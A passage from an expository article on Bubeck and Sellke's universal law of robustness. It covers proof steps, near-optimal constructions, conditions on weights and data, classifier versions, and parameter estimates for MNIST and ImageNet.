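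A model with real-valued parameters represents infinitely many functions, so the last step replaces them with a finite net. The parameters are bounded, and so is the rate at which the output changes with them, so a fine enough grid of parameter values contains a close approximation to every model. In Peter's version of the proof, the approximation changes each output by at most ε/16, so a model that fits by a margin of ε still fits by at least ε/2. Rounding the parameters could make a smooth model steeper, so the proof builds the net only from models that meet the smoothness limit. With 1,000 grid values per parameter, there are at most 1000^p functions, a number whose logarithm is about 6.9p. Replacing log N with p, up to a logarithmic factor, gives the theorem's √(nd/p).

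The law needs a limit on parameter size because a single parameter of unlimited size could encode an entire training set. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that fit noisy data far more smoothly than the law allows with bounded weights. Shmalo's proof for two-layer piecewise-linear networks doesn't need to limit the original weights, because it bounds how sharply the function can bend instead.

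### How close the bound is to the best possible

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that some models nearly achieve the bound. Their construction places a bump on each training point. The bump equals the label at that point and falls steadily to zero at a distance of 1/2. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere lie about 1.4 apart, so the bumps do not overlap, and their sum fits every label with L = 2. Each bump needs d numbers for its centre and one for its height, so the model has n(d + 1) parameters.

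With fewer parameters, we can place the bumps in a lower-dimensional space. If the model uses only m = p/n of the d coordinates, each bump needs only about m parameters. The distances between the points shrink by a factor of √(m/d), so the bumps must become narrower by the same factor, which makes them steeper. The Lipschitz constant therefore rises to about √(d/m) = √(nd/p).

For d = 10,000 and m = 100, this model uses about 100 times fewer parameters than the full construction, and L is about 10 times larger. The number of coordinates must be at least a multiple of log n, because with fewer, some projected points would lie too close together. The construction therefore covers parameter counts from about n, ignoring logarithmic factors, to n(d + 1). It is not a two-layer network, so it leaves open whether two-layer networks can achieve the same rate.

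### A worked example

Take n = 100,000 examples with purely random labels in d = 100 dimensions, and suppose the model fits them perfectly. Then ε/σ = 1 and nd is ten million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the law gives:

| Parameters p | Parameters per example | Lower bound on L | Largest change that L can guarantee to be harmless at a training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
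| 1,000,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is |f(x)|/L, with f(x) = ±1 and inputs of length about 1. Halving L requires four times as many parameters. Beyond ten million parameters, the formula gives L below 1. The actual L must be at least 1, because f differs by 2 between points with opposite labels, and two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart.

Less noise lowers the bound. A perfect fit has ε = σ², so the factor ε/σ equals σ. If annotators flip 10% of the labels, σ is 0.6, and the bound at 100,000 parameters falls from 10 to 6.

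The example shows how the bound scales, but the proved constants are much weaker. Peter's explicit version includes a factor of 1/512. At 100,000 parameters, this lowers the bound from 10 to about 0.02, well below the bound of 1 that holds anyway. With one parameter per example, the explicit bound would exceed 1 only for d above about 260,000, even ignoring the logarithmic factor.

### Deep networks and generalization

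For a network with D layers, the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), again up to constants and logarithms. A small change to a weight in an early layer can grow at every later layer, so the output's sensitivity to the parameters can increase exponentially with depth. The net then needs exponentially more grid values per parameter, so the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to D. At the same p, going from 1 layer to 100 lowers the bound by a factor of 10. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image, p counts each shared weight once.

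The same proof limits how far a model's error on new data can exceed its training error. Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of how large this gap can get. It is the largest average product of sign and output that any model in the class achieves when each training input is assigned a random sign. For outputs between −1 and 1, it is at most 1, and a value near 1 means that the class can memorize random labels. Counting parameters alone gives an upper bound of about √(p/n). Bubeck and Sellke showed that for models with Lipschitz constant L, isoperimetry improves this bound to about L·√(p/(nd)), provided that value is at least about 1/√n.

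In the worked example with one million parameters, parameter counting gives an uninformative bound of 3.2. For models with L = 1, the improved bound is about 0.32, so a smooth enough model can be unable to memorize the noise even with ten times as many parameters as examples. Von Berg and colleagues derived a similar bound for classifiers that jump from one answer to another and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. They measured robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, and again found that a robust fit to noisy labels takes about nd parameters.

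## How far does the law reach, in theory and in trained networks?

The universal law assumes bounded weights and data that satisfy isoperimetry, and it measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant of a function fitted to numerical labels. Real networks and data may not meet any of these conditions. Later work has shown where they are necessary and what happens without them.

### How large may the weights be?

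Bubeck and Sellke's three-layer counterexample, which shows that the law needs some limit on the weights, has a single adjustable parameter. The signs of the d coordinates divide the unit sphere into 2^d cells. If there are at most 2^d/100 random training points, at least three quarters of them will almost certainly each have their own cell. Therefore, some assignment of +1 or −1 to the cells matches all of those points' labels. The 2^(2^d) assignments can be numbered, and the parameter is the number of a matching assignment.

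The function is also fairly smooth. The construction does not fit points extremely close to a border between cells, so the function can change gradually from one cell to the next. Its Lipschitz constant is at most about 100·d^1.5, or 25,000 for d = 40. With p = 1 and the largest permitted n, about 11 billion, the law's formula √(nd/p) would require about 660,000. The gap widens quickly with d because n can grow exponentially in d.

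For d = 40, the parameter can have more than 300 billion digits. The full theorem multiplies p by a logarithm that grows with the range of the weights, so this one parameter counts as roughly 2^d ordinary ones and does not contradict the law.

The limit hardly matters for networks on real computers. A 32-bit parameter has at most 2^32 values, so a model with p such parameters can represent at most 2^(32p) functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22p, so the counting argument for finite classes gives the law with no further condition on the weights.

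The 2020 conjecture about two-layer networks allowed weights of any size, so it needed a different proof. Shmalo replaced the net of parameter values with a net of functions. A ReLU neuron switches on along a hyperplane, where the network's output has a kink. Suppose the slope across the hyperplane is β on one side and β + α on the other. Both must lie between −L and L, so the size of the kink, |α|, is at most 2L.

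This holds no matter how large the original weights are. Two neurons with coefficients 1,000,000 and −999,999 on the same hyperplane produce a kink of size 1, and Shmalo merges them into one neuron. Neurons on different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other's kinks, because most points on one hyperplane lie on none of the others. Every smooth two-layer ReLU network therefore has an equivalent description with bounded coefficients, and a finite net can cover all such descriptions. On the unit sphere, the argument needs at least three dimensions.

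Shmalo's bound depends on the number of distinct kinks, so redundant neurons do not weaken it. Nobody knows whether its extra logarithmic factor is necessary.

The argument fails for smooth activations because a network that uses them can be smooth even when its coefficients are large. For example, if ψ is smooth, the two-neuron function 1,000·ψ(t + 0.001) − 1,000·ψ(t) is close to the slope of ψ at t, and approximating the slope with a shift smaller than 0.001 requires even larger coefficients. For arbitrary Lipschitz activations, Shmalo proved the conjecture only for very narrow networks, mainly those with one to three neurons, and only when there are many more examples than dimensions.

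### Which data does the law cover?

Without isoperimetry, the law loses its factor of d. Yihan Wu, Heng Huang and Hongyang Zhang proved in 2023 that for any data in a bounded region, fitting below the noise level requires L of at least order √(n/p), up to logarithms. This bound falls to 1 once p reaches n, so it gives no reason to use more parameters than the classical count of n. They also proved a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters, because many points in a low-dimensional region must lie close together. With 100,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 316 in two dimensions and 1.1 in 100 dimensions.

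Peter studied a condition weaker than isoperimetry, called exponential concentration:

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−√d·t/(√c·L)).

The weaker condition has t instead of t² in the exponent, so large deviations can be more likely. For d = 10,000, c = 1 and L = 1, it allows a chance of up to 1.3% of a deviation of 0.05, whereas isoperimetry keeps that chance below 1 in 100,000. The weaker condition covers, for example, inputs whose coordinates are independent Laplace variables, which have heavier tails than Gaussians.

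Peter proved that the law keeps its rate and constant under exponential concentration, provided the model is not too large. The condition allows at most about 16 parameters per example, and fewer if the weights have a wide range. But a smooth fit is supposed to need about d parameters per example, which in high dimension is far above this limit. For such large models, Peter's bound is of order √d·n/p, which falls to 1 when p reaches about n√d. For d = 10,000, this proves only that a smooth fit needs about 100 parameters per example, instead of the expected 10,000, up to constants and logarithms.

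For some data, the weaker bound is the best possible. But Peter's example uses a dimension exponential in the size of the model, so the full law might still hold in moderate dimensions. It is also unknown how strongly real images concentrate. In a small experiment with synthetic Gaussian data, von Berg and colleagues increased the variance of the inputs, which weakens concentration, and found that robustness then improved less with network width.

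### From smooth functions to classifiers

A small Lipschitz constant L is little evidence by itself that a classifier is robust. Dividing the classifier's output by 100 also divides L by 100, but every answer stays the same because only the sign counts. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem still holds, since the smaller outputs no longer fit the labels. An output of 0.01 for a label of 1 has a squared error of 0.98, though a user who needs only the sign can accept that error. Louis Béthune and colleagues showed in 2022 that the most accurate classifiers always include one with L = 1.

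The protected distance |f(x)|/L avoids this problem because rescaling multiplies |f(x)| and L by the same factor. Von Berg and colleagues proved a version of the law for the average of this distance over inputs. It applies to classifiers whose training error is lower, by a margin ε, than the error any classifier in the class can achieve on new data. Their average protected distance is at most of order √(p/(nd))/ε, up to logarithms and a term of order 1/√d, so keeping it constant as d grows takes about nd parameters. One steep spot far from any real input can still raise L and so reduce this average. Von Berg and colleagues' similar bound on the average distance to the decision boundary avoids this weakness because it does not involve L.

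Von Berg and colleagues say that both results extend to data in several separate clusters. The results are most informative there, because in a single isoperimetric cluster, any classifier that gives each answer to a substantial fraction of the inputs has a decision boundary within about 1/√d of most inputs, no matter how many parameters it has.

Von Berg and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. The fully connected networks had four or eight hidden layers with 128 to 2,048 neurons each. The researchers estimated each image's distance to the decision boundary by attacking it with larger and larger changes until the network classified it differently. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off. It also grew in networks that have no finite Lipschitz constant because their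 neurons jump between two values.

This agrees with the direction of the law but does not test its rate. An attack can fail to find the shortest successful change, so the measured distances may be too large. Test accuracy also rose with width, and on CIFAR-10 it was still only about 50% for the fully connected networks. Wider networks may therefore have been more robust because they had learned the task better.

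### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments in a discussion they called "highly speculative". Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained networks of several sizes on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, which is no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters. It reached about 95% at around 3 million.

The law's estimate, nd, depends on which dimension we use for d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer directions. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives about 1 to 10 million parameters. The classical count gives only 60,000, one per image. The observed range of 200,000 to 3 million is closer to the law's estimate, though its lower end is below what the law should allow.

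For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke took the effective dimension to be a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 values in each image. This gave an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters for a robust model. Robustly trained ImageNet models had 100 million to 1 billion parameters in 2021, so they suggested that robust models might not exist yet because networks were still too small.

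That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed dimension, as multiplying it by the number of images shows:

| Dataset | Assumed dimension | Estimated parameters, nd |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Just over 10 (published estimates) | Just over 600,000 |
| MNIST | 15 to 150 (Bubeck and Sellke) | 0.9 to 9 million |
| MNIST | 784 (all pixels) | 47 million |
| ImageNet | 40 (published estimate) | 560 million |
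| ImageNet | About 700 to 7,000 (implied by Bubeck and Sellke's range) | 10 to 100 billion |
| ImageNet | 200,000 (all values) | 2.8 trillion |

Bubeck and Sellke themselves cite the published estimates. If the figure of 40 for ImageNet is right, some models in 2021 were already large enough, and a shortage of parameters would not explain their lack of robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke note that the scale of the data also matters. In terms of isoperimetry, a sphere of radius r behaves like a unit sphere of dimension d/r². If photographs of one class formed a cluster of radius 0.2, an effective dimension of 40 would count as 1,000, and the estimate would rise to 14 billion. Without a measurement of this scale, the ImageNet estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of 25.

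The comparison with MNIST has other weaknesses. Madry and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change, while the law uses Euclidean distance. They measured accuracy on new images under attack, while the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant. The noise level is also unclear, because MNIST has few wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke estimated it using the error of a reasonably good model, a couple of percent.

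The proved constants do not give a usable threshold either. Take Peter's explicit version of the law with 200,000 parameters and choose everything else to make the bound as large as possible: all 784 pixels as the dimension, purely random labels, and the smallest logarithm that the theorem allows. With c = 1, the bound is

L ≥ (1/512)·√(60,000 × 784/(200,000 × 3.9)) ≈ 0.015.

This is far below the bound of 1 that holds for any fit to both labels. The law would require more than 1 at this size only if the images had more than 3 million dimensions. The MNIST networks therefore neither violate nor confirm the theorem. The theorem describes how the required size grows with n and d, and the numerical estimates depend on the guess that the true constants are close to 1.

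The general pattern across experiments supports the law better. Bubeck and Sellke cite several studies, including those by Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille and by Sven Gowal and colleagues, in which increasing network size improved robustness much more than it usually improves ordinary accuracy. The law is one explanation for this. To test it directly, researchers would have to vary n, d and label noise separately, keep the training method fixed, and check whether the required network size scales with nd.

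### When does a larger model help?

A model can have enough parameters for a smooth fit and still not be smooth. Simone Bombari, Shayan Kiyani and Marco Mondelli showed this in 2023 for random-features models, in which the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and training adjusts only the output weights. By their measure of sensitivity, these models remain fragile however large they are. They also studied neural tangent kernel models, which approximate a wide network whose weights barely move during training. With a suitable activation, these models become robust once p reaches about nd. Whether a model gets near the limit set by its number of parameters therefore depends on its architecture and training.

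Developers can also avoid the limit by not fitting the noise. A model that predicts the average label for each input has a squared error close to the noise level, so the law does not constrain it. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early can have this effect, citing experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. In adversarial training, the error on attacked training images can keep falling while the error on attacked test images rises, so stopping earlier gives a more robust model.

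The law applies to a language model only if the model's training error falls below the noise level. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the law may help explain why large language models generalize, because these models have the capacity to reach almost zero training loss. But this capacity alone does not show that their training error falls below the noise level.

The law still applies when a large network is shrunk after training. A small network trained to imitate a large one is subject to the law like any other small network. Pruning, which removes most of a network's weights, is a less obvious case because the data can influence which weights remain. Suppose a developer keeps one million 32-bit weights out of a billion. Each weight's value adds about 22 to the logarithm of the number of possible functions, and its position adds at most about 21. Accounting for the positions therefore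 at most roughly doubles the logarithm, which lowers the bound on L by a factor of no more than about 1.4.

A smooth fit to the training data does not guarantee robust accuracy on new data. The bump construction in Bubeck and Sellke's paper fits every training label with a Lipschitz constant of 2, but a new random point on a high-dimensional sphere almost always lies outside all the bumps. The function outputs zero there, so it fits the training set robustly but does not predict the labels of new points.

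Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the law and robust accuracy on new data "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves an inequality that connects the two. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and average squared training error R, its error when an attacker can move the training inputs by up to ρ is at most (√R + Lρ)². On new inputs, its expected error is at least the noise level σ², with or without an attacker. If the model fits the training data perfectly and L = 1, ρ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.36, its error under attack is at most 0.01 on the training data but at least 0.36 on new data.

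This gap comes from noise in the new labels, so it does not show that the model's predictions are fragile. Even the best possible predictor has an expected error of 0.36. More and colleagues also derived lower bounds on L from the gap, but those bounds do not involve the number of parameters, so how a model's size affects its robust accuracy on new data remains open.
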